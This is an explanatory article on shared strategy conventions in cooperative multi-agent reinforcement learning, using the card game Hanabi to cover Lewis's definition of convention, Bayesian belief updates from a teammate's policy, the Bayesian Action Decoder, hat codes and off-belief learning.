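# Shared strategy conventions in cooperative multi-agent teams

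## What is a shared team convention, and when does a team need one?

A convention is a regular way of acting that each member of a group follows because it expects the others to, when another way would also have worked. Philosophers have used the idea to explain money, property and language. In artificial intelligence it matters mostly in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The members of such a team usually see different things and often cannot talk freely, so a member has to get much of its information about a teammate's knowledge by watching what the teammate does. But a member that doesn't know the strategy behind an action can learn only from the action's direct effects.

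Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose a game has just started, and your teammate points to one of your cards and says it is green. The only playable green card at this stage is a 1, and three of the ten green cards in the deck are 1s, so if you can see no other green cards, playing yours would fail seven times in ten. But if the two of you have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the same hint makes the play safe.

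*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a nearly identical example to define *grounded information*, which is what an action reveals through the rules of the environment, whatever strategy the actor follows. Here, the grounded information is that the card is green. The inference that it is playable fails if the teammate was following a rule other than "green means play". Such rules can be much more arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that makes a partner play the first card from the left. Nothing in the game connects blue with that card, but the convention works if both players know it.

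### Policies, conventions and blueprints

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for every possible history of what it has seen and done, and a *joint policy* consists of one policy for each team member. A convention, unlike either of these, implies that people expect something of one another. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) starts from coordination problems, which are situations where people have several ways of fitting their actions together to everyone's benefit. Two friends face one when they want to dine together and like two restaurants equally well, and so do drivers, who can all keep right or all keep left.

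The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. A regularity R in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention if five things hold whenever the situation comes up, and if it is common knowledge that they hold:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
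4. Everyone wants all to follow R, provided that all but at most one do.
5. There is another regularity, R′, incompatible with R, and everyone would want all to follow R′, provided that all but at most one did.

Driving on the right meets all five conditions. If everybody else keeps right, keeping right is your *best response*, the policy that does best when the other members' policies stay fixed, and the other drivers want you to keep right too. Nobody has a reason to deviate, so the convention sustains itself. It is arbitrary in the sense of the fifth condition, since keeping left would also have worked. The definition doesn't require R to be the best regularity available. A group can be stuck with a mediocre convention, just as it can rely on a good one, because no member does better by deviating alone. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

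It is less clear how arbitrary a convention has to be. Bard, Foerster and colleagues observed in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that complete beginners start signalling playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards that hints have only partly identified, without any prior agreement. So people may be able to work out "green means play" from a teammate's likely purpose, but nobody could work out "blue means play the leftmost card" that way. Some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat conventionality as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution was to emerge. On that view, both rules are conventions, but the leftmost-card rule is much more conventional.

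*Common knowledge* is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may have heard the news but think that no one else has. Once somebody says it aloud, it is common knowledge. A convention needs common knowledge because each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Suppose Liz and Robert, a couple, have lost each other in a department store with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there, and she will go only if she expects him. He therefore has to expect her to expect him, and so on, and this reasoning alone never gives either of them a reason to pick that floor. If it is common knowledge that both will go to the second floor, they have all the expectations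 they need. Critics such as Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked Lewis's condition that a convention must be common knowledge.

The designer of a team can meet this requirement by giving every agent the same complete plan and building each one to assume that the others will follow it. A *blueprint* is a complete joint policy that all members know and have agreed to follow, except where an agreed rule overrides it. Lewis's conventions, by contrast, need no agreement, and a convention may settle only part of what the team does. Bard and colleagues accordingly treat a convention as a constraint on a policy. Human Hanabi players mostly use such partial rules. One of their written guides states that no guide could cover every situation, and players improvise the rest.

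Conventions are easy to confuse with commands, messages with fixed meanings, and norms backed by sanctions. A command needs someone with the authority to give it, but a convention can arise with nobody in charge, as when inmates of prisoner-of-war camps settled on a currency such as cigarettes. A message with a fixed meaning, like the hint that a card is green, stays true whatever strategy the sender follows, whereas what a conventional signal tells the receiver depends on that strategy. People follow a norm backed by sanctions because others punish or reproach those who break it, but they follow a convention because breaking it would leave them worse off even if nobody punished them. Lewis thought that conventions would tend to turn into norms; the philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a group could in principle keep a convention without ever treating it as a norm.

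### Hanabi, and how far literal hints go

Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four in games of four or five players. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens and points out every card of a chosen colour or rank in a teammate's hand. A discard returns a token. A played card stays on the table if it is the next card in its stack. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out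 and everyone has taken one last turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Much research instead counts the cards already on the stacks, which makes some scores hard to compare.

Hints are scarce in Hanabi, and Bard and colleagues calculated how many a team can give. Of the 50 cards, the team wants to play 25 and can spare the other 25. When the deck runs out, the players still hold at least ten cards. With two players, each hand can contain at most one card they still mean to play, so at least eight spare cards are never discarded and the team gets at most 17 tokens from discarding. Adding the eight tokens at the start and four from completed stacks (the fifth ends the game) gives at most 29 hints, and fewer in larger teams. Fully identifying 25 cards takes 50 facts, a colour and a rank for each.

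One hint can cover several cards, and some cards can be played knowing only their number, since any 1 is playable at the start. The count therefore does not quite prove that literal hints could never be enough for a lucky deal. But the hint that covers the most cards is often not the one the team needs. Telling a teammate about four blue cards reveals more than telling another about a single 1, but early in the game the hint about the 1 is worth more because its owner can play the card at once.

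Hanabi also lets researchers calculate grounded information exactly. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives a small example. Hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, and to rank 2, 3, 4 or 5, and no hint bears on the rest of the hand. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Excluding the copies the player can see leaves eight cards it could be, of which three (one red 2 and two blue 4s) are playable. On grounded information, the play therefore fails with probability 5/8. This calculation uses the content of every hint but ignores the teammate's reasons for choosing it.

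In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) applied the same calculation to the green card. Some of their players were agents trained by off-belief learning, a method from Hu and colleagues that trains agents in levels. Level-1 agents learn to read past actions only for their grounded content, and agents at each later level may read more into them. When level-5 agents played a card directly after a colour hint had touched it, 41.1% of the plays should have failed based on grounded information, but only 0.8% did. In the same situation, level-1 agents failed only one percentage point less often than predicted, while people on the online site hanab.live failed 40.9 points less often.

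The human players also used the *finesse*, in which a hint about one card is a cue to play a different card from an agreed position in the hand. When people played a card that had received no hint, straight after a colour hint about another card, the failure rate predicted from the hints' literal content was 69.6%, and the actual rate was 5.7%. The community on that site publishes and teaches its conventions, so these figures describe trained players, not casual ones. A lower failure rate than predicted also does not strictly establish a convention. Fukushima and colleagues proved that, if the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what the game has shown, a systematic gap between the predicted and actual rates means the teammate's choices carried information beyond their literal content. A teammate who merely had a habit of hinting playable cards would also produce such a gap, though that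 explanation is hard to believe for the finesse.

### The formal model

Researchers usually describe a team of this kind as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP: the standard model of a team with one shared reward and different private observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, whose parts look like this in Hanabi:

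| Symbol | Meaning | In Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | two to five players |
| S | the possible states, with a starting distribution b₀ | the order of the deck, all hands, stacks, tokens and lives; b₀ is a fair shuffle |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | hint, discard or play |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a leads from state s to s′ | the rules for moving cards and tokens |
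| R(s, a) | the one reward that the whole team receives | a point for each card that fits |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | the table, the hints and everyone else's cards |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of joint observation o after a leads to s′ | certainty, since the state fixes what each player sees |
| H, γ | the number of steps, and a discount on later rewards | the length of the game; no discount |

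At each step the agents act, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives a single reward. (In Hanabi, all but one of the players do nothing on any given turn.) No agent sees the state, so each chooses its actions using its *action-observation history* hᵢ, the sequence of everything it has done and observed so far. A policy πᵢ maps that history to an action, πᵢ(hᵢ) = aᵢ, and a joint policy is π = ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩. The value of a joint policy is the total reward the team can expect from the start if every agent follows its policy. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest value, and there is always an optimal one that is deterministic. The defining restriction is that an agent can act only on its own history, not on anything that only a teammate has seen.

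Game theorists call the same object a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies the two as identical by definition. This equivalence is why researchers can so easily apply results about conventions from one field to the other.

### Why a shared reward is not enough

When a team shares a common reward, no member can gain at a teammate's expense. If the members also had fast, free and perfect communication, they could act as one agent and would not need conventions. Without such communication, they have to choose actions that fit together and work out what the others know.

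Choosing compatible actions can be hard even when nothing is hidden. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with two strangers who each pick one of ten levers and earn a point if they pick the same one. There are ten perfect solutions, but strangers who choose at random can expect only 0.1 points. With a convention to pull the third lever, they would earn the full point. A central planner doesn't face this difficulty because it chooses for both players, so any of the ten solutions will do. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the team as a single decision-maker preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. A team of competent members needs no convention when everyone sees the whole state and only one joint action is best.

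Team members need to work out what the others know only when they see different things. A convention then affects what members infer from what they see, as well as breaking ties. An agent's *private belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden facts, written P(s | hᵢ, π), where s is the hidden facts, hᵢ is everything the agent has seen, and π is the policy the team has followed. Hu and colleagues noted in their paper on off-belief learning that one cannot assign a value to continuing from an agent's history without specifying the policy that led to it. For example, the same green hint leaves a player with one set of likely hands if the teammate names colours only for playable cards, and another if the teammate names colours at random.

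A small game of the kind Lewis studied shows why the whole strategy matters. Your teammate can see your one card, which is equally likely to be playable now or precious, meaning the last copy of a card the team will need later. The teammate hints either its colour or its rank, and you either play the card or keep it. Assume that the literal content of the hint doesn't help you decide. One convention is to hint colour for a playable card and rank for a precious one. The reverse works equally well. You and your teammate succeed every time if you share either convention, but fail every time if you each follow a different one.

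If the teammate hints colour in both situations, the colour hint becomes worthless, and a listener who plays on it will be wrong half the time. The teammate still follows the colour-for-playable convention whenever the card is playable, but hinting colour for precious cards as well has changed what the hint means. Bard and colleagues point out that in Hanabi, how players will respond to a signal depends on which other situations players use the same signal in, so nobody can judge a way of signalling one situation at a time. A turn without a hint can also be informative. If a team always hints playable cards when it can, the lack of a hint is some evidence that there was nothing to play.

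The interdependence can also trap a team in a poor pair of policies. If your teammate hints colour whatever the card is, and you ignore hints, the pair does no better than guessing, but neither of you gains by changing policy alone. Each policy is a best response to the other, and game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium.

*Self-play* means training or testing all the parts of one joint policy together. *Cross-play* means testing combinations of agents from separate training runs or separate authors. In the lever game, the self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained in 2020 earned the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, because self-play had rewarded each pair for agreeing on a lever, no matter which one. *Zero-shot coordination* is the task of producing agents that work with separately produced partners at the first meeting,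 and researchers usually measure success at it by cross-play. A team whose score collapses in cross-play must have been relying on some convention, but, as Fukushima and Puphal complain, the drop in score does not show which convention it was or when in the game the players used it.

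## How does a known convention let an agent interpret a teammate's action?

An agent that knows its teammate's policy can interpret an action by working out which situations would have led the teammate to take it. It does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the calculation for teams whose members know one another's policies.

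Let s be one possible account of the game so far, hidden cards included, and let b(s) be the probability that the agent currently gives to it. Each account fixes what the teammate has seen, so the agent can work out how likely the teammate's policy π was to choose any given action. The teammate now takes action a, and the agent observes the result, o. The agent updates its belief in three steps:

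1. It multiplies b(s) by π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a if s is true.
2. It multiplies the result by P(o | s, a), the probability of observing o if s is true and the teammate does a.
3. Having done this for every s, it divides each product by the sum of them all, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The sum is the same for every s, so the rule is usually written without it:

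b′(s) ∝ b(s) × π(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

The last factor depends only on the rules of the environment, and it supplies the grounded information. After a hint of "green", for example, it is zero for any hand whose green cards are not exactly the ones the teammate pointed to. The agent learns from the convention only through the middle factor, π(a | s). An agent that doesn't know the policy might treat this factor as equal for every s. The factor would then cancel out in the third step, leaving only the grounded information.

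If the policy is deterministic, π(a | s) is always 1 or 0, so each update either keeps a possible state or rules it out. A Hanabi player considers each hand it might be holding, works out what the teammate would have done on seeing it, and rules out the hand if that differs from what the teammate did. There are nearly ten million possible five-card hands at the start of a two-player game, but hints and discards soon reduce that number. Lerer and colleagues found that a program could store the remaining possibilities and update them explicitly.

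### An invented example

Suppose you hold a card that is playable with probability 0.3. Under your team's convention, your teammate hints the card with probability 0.8 if it is playable and 0.05 if it is not. (These numbers are made up for illustration. Assume too that the literal content of the hint is equally likely either way, so that the last factor cancels.)

| | Playable | Not playable | Sum |
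|---|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Belief × probability of a hint | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240 | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.275 |
| **Belief after a hint** | 0.240 ÷ 0.275 ≈ **0.87** | 0.13 | 1 |
| Belief × probability of no hint | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.725 |
| **Belief after no hint** | 0.060 ÷ 0.725 ≈ **0.08** | 0.92 | 1 |

Under the convention, a hint raises the probability that the card is playable from 0.3 to about 0.87. If your teammate instead gave hints with probability, say, 0.4 whether or not the card was playable, multiplying by the prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 would give 0.12 and 0.28, and the probability that the card is playable would stay at 0.3.

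The information in an action therefore depends on the teammate's policy as much as on the action itself. If the chance that your teammate would give the same hint about an unplayable card rises from 0.05 to 0.4, and nothing else changes, the hint raises your belief that the card is playable only to 0.46. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) calls the actions a teammate would have taken in other situations *counterfactual actions*. They have no counterpart in problems with a single decision-maker who remembers everything. Such a decision-maker can update its belief from the action alone, whereas a team has to take account of the whole rule that produced the action, as *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) points out.

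The absence of a hint is also evidence, and here it lowers the belief from 0.3 to 0.08. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the teammate hints playable cards. A teammate who hinted 16% of playable cards and 1% of the others would keep the same ratio of 16 to 1, so a hint would still raise the belief to 0.87. But silence would lower it only to 0.27, because this teammate rarely hints even when a card is playable. If the team has run out of information tokens, the teammate cannot hint, so silence leaves the belief at 0.3.

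This inference assumes that you know your teammate's policy. If you have the wrong policy, you can become confident of something false or rule out every possibility. For example, Bard and colleagues report that SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible identity when its partners do not follow its rules.

### Private and public beliefs

The example gave the teammate fixed probabilities of hinting, but a sensible teammate's behaviour would also depend on what they think you already know. They would not waste a token on a card you were about to play, so you have to consider what they believe about your beliefs to interpret their silence. That in turn depends on how they think you interpreted their last hint, and so on. Some formal models have agents track these nested beliefs, but Foerster and colleagues note that the computation is often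 intractable.

A *public belief* avoids the regress. It is the set of probabilities over the hidden facts given only what is common knowledge in the team. In Hanabi, that includes the cards on the table, the discards, every hint and every past action. If all the players use the same method to calculate these probabilities, they get the same results, so your teammate can calculate what you would infer from the last hint using public information alone.

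Each player's private belief uses more information than the public belief. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a player who holds the yellow 5, the only one in the deck. The other players can see it, so each of them knows that their own hand has no yellow 5. The holder does not know that they know this, so this fact is not part of the public belief. If a hint later lets the holder work out that the card is the yellow 5, everyone can follow the reasoning and the fact becomes public.

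A player can track the public belief to interpret others' actions and still act on its own private knowledge, as SmartBot does. Bard and colleagues describe how SmartBot plays or discards cards that its partners do not realise it knows to be safe, so they do not need to use a hint to tell it.

Finding everything that is common knowledge can take a lot of computation, because the definition involves an endless series of conditions. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, therefore distinguish it from *public knowledge*, the part of common knowledge that all players learn from the game at the same time. Public knowledge is easy to compute, and in card games a program can usually rely on the history of public events alone.

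### The imaginary coordinator

Team members who choose their actions using only the public belief are easy to coordinate, but each ignores its private information. If they use that information freely, nobody can plan for the whole team, because the value of one member's choice depends on the others' policies. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) explains this dilemma and two responses to it.

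One approach is to fix every member's policy but one, find the best response for the remaining member, and repeat with each member in turn. The process stops when no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own policy. It can stop at a poor joint policy, such as one in which one player hints colour whatever the card is and the other ignores hints. Mahajan and Mannan warn that the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy.

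The other response comes from control engineers who were working on problems such as sensor networks and smart grids. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagined a coordinator who sees only what all the agents know. The coordinator cannot tell an agent which action to take, since the right action may depend on something only the agent has seen. So the coordinator issues a *prescription*, a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might have seen privately. Each round then goes like this:

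1. From the common information, the coordinator forms a public belief about the hidden state and about everyone's private information.
2. The coordinator chooses one prescription for each agent, using that belief.
3. Each agent looks up its own private information in its prescription and takes the action it finds there.
4. The agents' actions and observations add something to the common information, and the coordinator updates the public belief. The update uses both the new information and the prescriptions that led to it.

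In the game from the previous section, a colour or rank hint has to tell you whether your card is playable or precious. The coordinator can give your teammate one of four prescriptions: always hint colour, always hint rank, hint colour for playable and rank for precious, or the reverse. Because it compares whole rules, the coordinator can work out in advance that the first two would leave you guessing, while either of the last two would let you succeed every time. The last two work equally well, so it can choose either one.

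Nayyar and colleagues proved that every joint policy for the original team corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and that every coordinator strategy corresponds to a joint policy, so nothing is lost by looking at the problem this way. Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker with perfect memory, the team's problem becomes a single-agent problem in which the coordinator chooses rules instead of actions. Standard methods for planning under uncertainty then apply, including dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best choice for each possible belief.

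The smallest example shows how this shortens a search. Two agents both see one common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each then chooses between two actions. An agent's policy has to cover four combinations of bits, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies and there are 256 pairs of policies. The coordinator treats the two values of the common bit separately. For each value, an agent has only 2² = 4 prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator examines 32 pairs in all.

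Mahajan and Mannan call the coordinator fictitious and note that every agent can carry out its computations, since they use only information that every agent has. Sokota and colleagues picture each player carrying an identical copy of the coordinator. The copies receive the same public observations, so they issue the same prescriptions without the agents exchanging messages. If the choice of prescriptions involves chance, the agents also need a common source of randomness. In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, each agent plans by running its own simulations, and all agents use the same random number generator so that their plans are identical.

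This arrangement works only if everybody knows the rules. To update the public belief after your action, I have to know which private observations your prescription would have turned into that action, so I need the whole prescription and not just the line you used. If I have the rest of it wrong, my public belief will differ from yours after the update. My copy of the coordinator may then issue different prescriptions from your copy at the next step, even though we have watched the same events. The rules also have to be common knowledge, because you have to rely on my having made the same update.

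The drawback is that there are too many prescriptions for any program to compare one by one. A player in two-player Hanabi has up to 20 actions (five plays, five discards and ten hints) and may at first see any of nearly ten million hands. A prescription assigns an action to every one of those hands, so there are roughly 20 to the power of ten million prescriptions.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

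In 2019, Foerster and colleagues presented the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), the first attempt to make this approach work in a game as large as Hanabi. In this reinforcement learning method, the learner acts as the coordinator. It receives the public belief and the public features of the game and chooses a prescription, which they call a deterministic partial policy.

BAD uses a neural network to build prescriptions without listing them all. The network takes in the public information and one possible private observation, which in two-player Hanabi is the partner's hand, and outputs a probability for each action. BAD then randomly draws an action from those probabilities for every possible observation, which gives a complete prescription. Foerster and colleagues assume that the draws for different observations are independent, so the network needs to represent only one set of probabilities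 per observation. Its task therefore grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of observations.

In BAD, the players share a random seed before the game, so they all draw the same prescription. A learner has to vary its behaviour at random to discover anything new, but random behaviour is hard to interpret. If one player occasionally gives an odd hint on its own, its partner will misread it, and the learner may wrongly conclude that the hint was a bad idea. The shared seed deals with this problem because the players try out each randomly chosen prescription together, and they all know what each action means under it.

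After each action, the players update the public belief by sampling possible hands from it and keeping those for which the prescription would have produced the observed action. Each update used 3,000 sampled hands in training and 20,000 in the final tests. A two-player game starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, far too many to store, so BAD keeps a separate probability distribution for each card and then adjusts the distributions repeatedly because two players cannot hold the same copy. For stability, it also mixes in 1% of a belief computed without conventions.

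In 100,000 two-player test games, BAD averaged 24.174 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. That average counts cards played before a third lost life; under the published rules, the same agent averaged 23.917. Both were records for two players at the time. The most useful comparison is with a similar learning agent that received the best available belief from hints and card counts, but no inferences from its partner's choices. It averaged 23.919 on the lenient scoring and played 47.5% of its games perfectly. Reasoning about the partner's choices therefore went with a gain of only a quarter of a point on average, but with a good many more perfect games. (The comparison agent also relied on a network with memory, so the beliefs were not the only difference between the two.)

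Foerster and colleagues measured how far the players' beliefs about each card were from the truth during BAD's games. They found that including inferences from actions reduced the remaining uncertainty by about 40%, compared with using only the hints' content and card counting. They also describe this as 40% of the information coming from conventions, though strictly that is a different quantity.

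Some of BAD's conventions are easy to spot in its game records. When one player hinted red or yellow, the other played its newest card on the next turn in over 80% of cases. A player normally knows least about its newest card, so this convention gets a card played with a single hint. After a white or blue hint, the other player discarded its newest card more than a quarter of the time. BAD also sometimes tried to play cards that it could not legally add to a stack, apparently accepting the loss of a life to convey something to its partner.

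Later methods have beaten the two-player score of 23.92 that BAD reached under the strict rules. Lerer and colleagues report a record of 24.08 for its successor, the Simplified Action Decoder, which they then raised to 24.61 by adding search on top of a learned blueprint.

Sokota and colleagues report that the shortcuts that let BAD handle Hanabi also prevent it from finding the best joint policy, even in games small enough to solve by brute force. On six tiny games, they compared a simple learning method that works with exact public beliefs against five methods that do not use them. The method with public beliefs solved all six games. Of the others, the best three solved four each and the worst solved one, even after the researchers had tuned them. Sokota and colleagues also built CAPI, a learning method that prioritizes finding the best policy over scaling to large games. It solved two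 larger games, with up to tens of thousands of states, in most of its runs, but it cannot handle Hanabi. The common information approach gives strong guarantees where a computer can carry it out exactly, and BAD's results in Hanabi show that an approximate version can still work well without them.

### Hat codes

Hat codes are conventions in which the meaning of a hint has almost nothing to do with its content. They come from a family of puzzles in which, for example, five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud in turn, and may agree on a plan beforehand. The first person says "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" if they see an even number. That guess is right only half the time, but it lets everyone else work out their own colour. If the first person said "blue" and you see an even number of blue hats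 on the other three people, your hat must be blue. The group averages 4.5 correct guesses out of 5, which is the best any plan can do.

Cox and colleagues turned this into a strategy for five-player Hanabi, where each player holds four cards. In place of two colours, they give each hand a number from 0 to 7, which stands for a recommended move:

- 0, 1, 2 or 3: play the first, second, third or fourth card.
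- 4, 5, 6 or 7: discard the first, second, third or fourth card.

A fixed list of priorities determines a hand's number. Playable 5s come first, then the playable card of lowest rank, then discarding a card that is already on the stacks, and so on down to discarding the first card. Anyone who can see a hand can therefore work out its number.

The hinter also has eight hints to choose from. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to the left stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. The hinter may name any rank or colour in that player's hand, so all eight hints are possible whenever the team has a token.

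Let Ann give the hint, with Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve to her left in that order. In an example from Cox and colleagues, the numbers of the four hands are 0, 4, 0 and 2. Ann adds them up, divides by 8 and keeps the remainder, which is what "modulo 8" means. The sum is 6, so she gives a colour hint to the third player to her left, Dee. Everyone at the table recognises this as a 6. Each of the others then subtracts the numbers of the three hands they can see, leaving out Ann's:

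| Player | Numbers the player sees | 6 minus their sum | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 0 | play the first card |
| Cal | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 | discard the first card |
| Dee | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | play the first card |
| Eve | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | play the third card |

When the sum is 8 or more, Ann uses its remainder after division by 8. If Eve's number were 7, the total would be 11 and the remainder 3, so Ann would give Eve a rank hint. Eve would see that the other hands' numbers add up to 4 and calculate 3 − 4 = −1, which is 7 modulo 8, so she would discard her fourth card.

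One choice among eight hints carries three bits of information, yet it gives all four listeners a three-bit recommendation, because each listener already knows three of the four numbers and uses the hint to work out the missing one. Each listener then updates their beliefs by ruling out every possible hand whose number does not fit. Ben, Cal and Eve learn this entirely from the convention, since the hint literally describes only Dee's cards. Ann and Ben must also agree on how to number the other listeners' hands, not only Ben's. If Ben used a different list of priorities from Ann's for Cal's hand, he would subtract the wrong number and misread his own recommendation.

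The recommendations can go out of date. Two players may both receive advice to play a red 2, and the second to play it will make an error. Cox and colleagues therefore have players follow advice to play a card if no card has been played since the hint. If one card has been played, they still follow the advice as long as the team has made fewer than two errors. In a million simulated games, teams often made two errors but never a third, and they averaged 23.00 points.

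Cox and colleagues also devised an *information strategy*, which uses the same eight hints to describe cards instead of recommending moves. For every card, the players keep a table of the colours and ranks it could still have. Each hint concerns the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable, and the players divide that card's remaining possibilities into eight numbered groups. In one of their examples, a card has 16 possibilities. Three are 1s that the team no longer needs, and these share one group. Six others each have their own group, and the last seven share another. A single hint therefore often identifies the card, and two hints always do unless the card is useless. The tables may contain only public information. A player who can privately rule out the yellow 5 still has to leave it in the table, or their groups would no longer match the other players' groups. The strategy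 averaged 24.68 points and earned a perfect score in just over 75% of games. When Cox and colleagues let the simulated players look at their own cards and follow a similar list of priorities, the average was 24.87.

The number of distinct signals limits such codes, and later programmers found ways to add more. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a programmer's blog post, describes a four-player bot by Jeff Wu that distinguishes three kinds of hint to each player: a colour hint that includes the leftmost card, a rank hint that includes it, and a hint that leaves it out. With three possible recipients, that makes nine signals. The hinter can use a fourth kind only when it is common knowledge that the recipient's hand has a second colour and a second rank besides those of the leftmost card. Otherwise the recipient, who cannot see the hand, would count a different number of signals.

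Bard and colleagues tested several kinds of bot under the published rules. HatBot uses the recommendation strategy, and WTFWThat uses a variant of the information strategy that works for any number of players. SmartBot follows conventions closer to human ones, and ACHA learned by self-play, without explicit beliefs.

| Bot | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTFWThat (hat code) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
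| HatBot (hat code) | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| ACHA (learned) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD (learned) | 23.92 | – | – | – |

WTFWThat got a perfect score in 91.5% of its five-player games. Its five-player average also beat the 24.87 points of Cox and colleagues' cheating players, who followed simple priorities and did not play as well as possible. Cox and colleagues had left open whether any legal strategy could do this. A bot by Bouzy that combined a hat code with search scored even higher with five players, at 24.92, but it depended on a relaxed rule that allowed hints matching no card. Lerer and colleagues later used search to set new records under the normal rules for three, four and five players as well.

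With two players, WTFWThat does worse than every other bot in the table that can play that version, and it almost never gets a perfect score. A hat code is efficient because one hint informs several listeners, but a two-player game has only one listener. There are also fewer distinct signals, because every hint has to go to the same person. Even with five players, WTFWThat's scores depend on bookkeeping that is easy for computers but not for people. Cox and colleagues thought that people could learn the recommendation strategy with a little practice, but Bard and colleagues judged the information strategy impractical for humans.

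## How well can a team do without conventions, and what do they add?

One way to measure what conventions add is to train a team without any and see how well it plays. Ordinary self-play can't produce such a team, because it rewards agents for understanding each other by any means. Giving the agents beliefs based only on grounded information doesn't work either. Hu and colleagues point out that the agents would still develop conventions, and the beliefs would no longer mean what they were supposed to.

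Off-belief learning prevents this by having each agent interpret every earlier action as if a fixed reference policy had chosen it, even if its teammates were following a different one. From the present move onwards, the agent assumes that everyone will follow the policy it is learning.

### The off-belief learning step

Call the reference policy π₀ and the policy being learned π₁. As before, s is one possible account of the game so far, hidden cards included, and hᵢ is everything agent i has seen and done. The agent chooses its action in three steps:

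1. It works out P(s | hᵢ, π₀), the probability of each account if everyone had followed π₀ up to now. This is the Bayesian update from the previous section, with π₀ as the teammate's policy.
2. For each possible action a, it works out V(s, a), the further reward the team can expect if s is true, the agent does a, and everyone then follows π₁. It averages these values over the possible accounts: Q(a | hᵢ) = Σₛ P(s | hᵢ, π₀) × V(s, a).
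3. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a | hᵢ) / τ), where τ is a small positive number called the temperature.

The agent picks the best action more reliably at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 1, an agent choosing between two actions worth 5 and 1 picks the better one about 98% of the time.

The assumptions about past and future are inconsistent, since teammates who will follow π₁ from now on have probably been following it all along. But this inconsistency removes the conventions. An agent gains nothing by giving a hint a hidden meaning, because its teammate will interpret the hint as if π₀ had chosen it. The agent can still gain from the hint's literal content, because it expects the teammate to use that content well.

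The simplest reference policy gives every action equal probability. The factor π₀(a | s) in Bayes' rule is then the same for every s, so it cancels and leaves only the grounded information. Hu and colleagues proved that any reference policy that ignores private information has the same effect. As the temperature approaches zero, the result is an optimal grounded policy, which always makes the best move given grounded beliefs and teammates who do the same.

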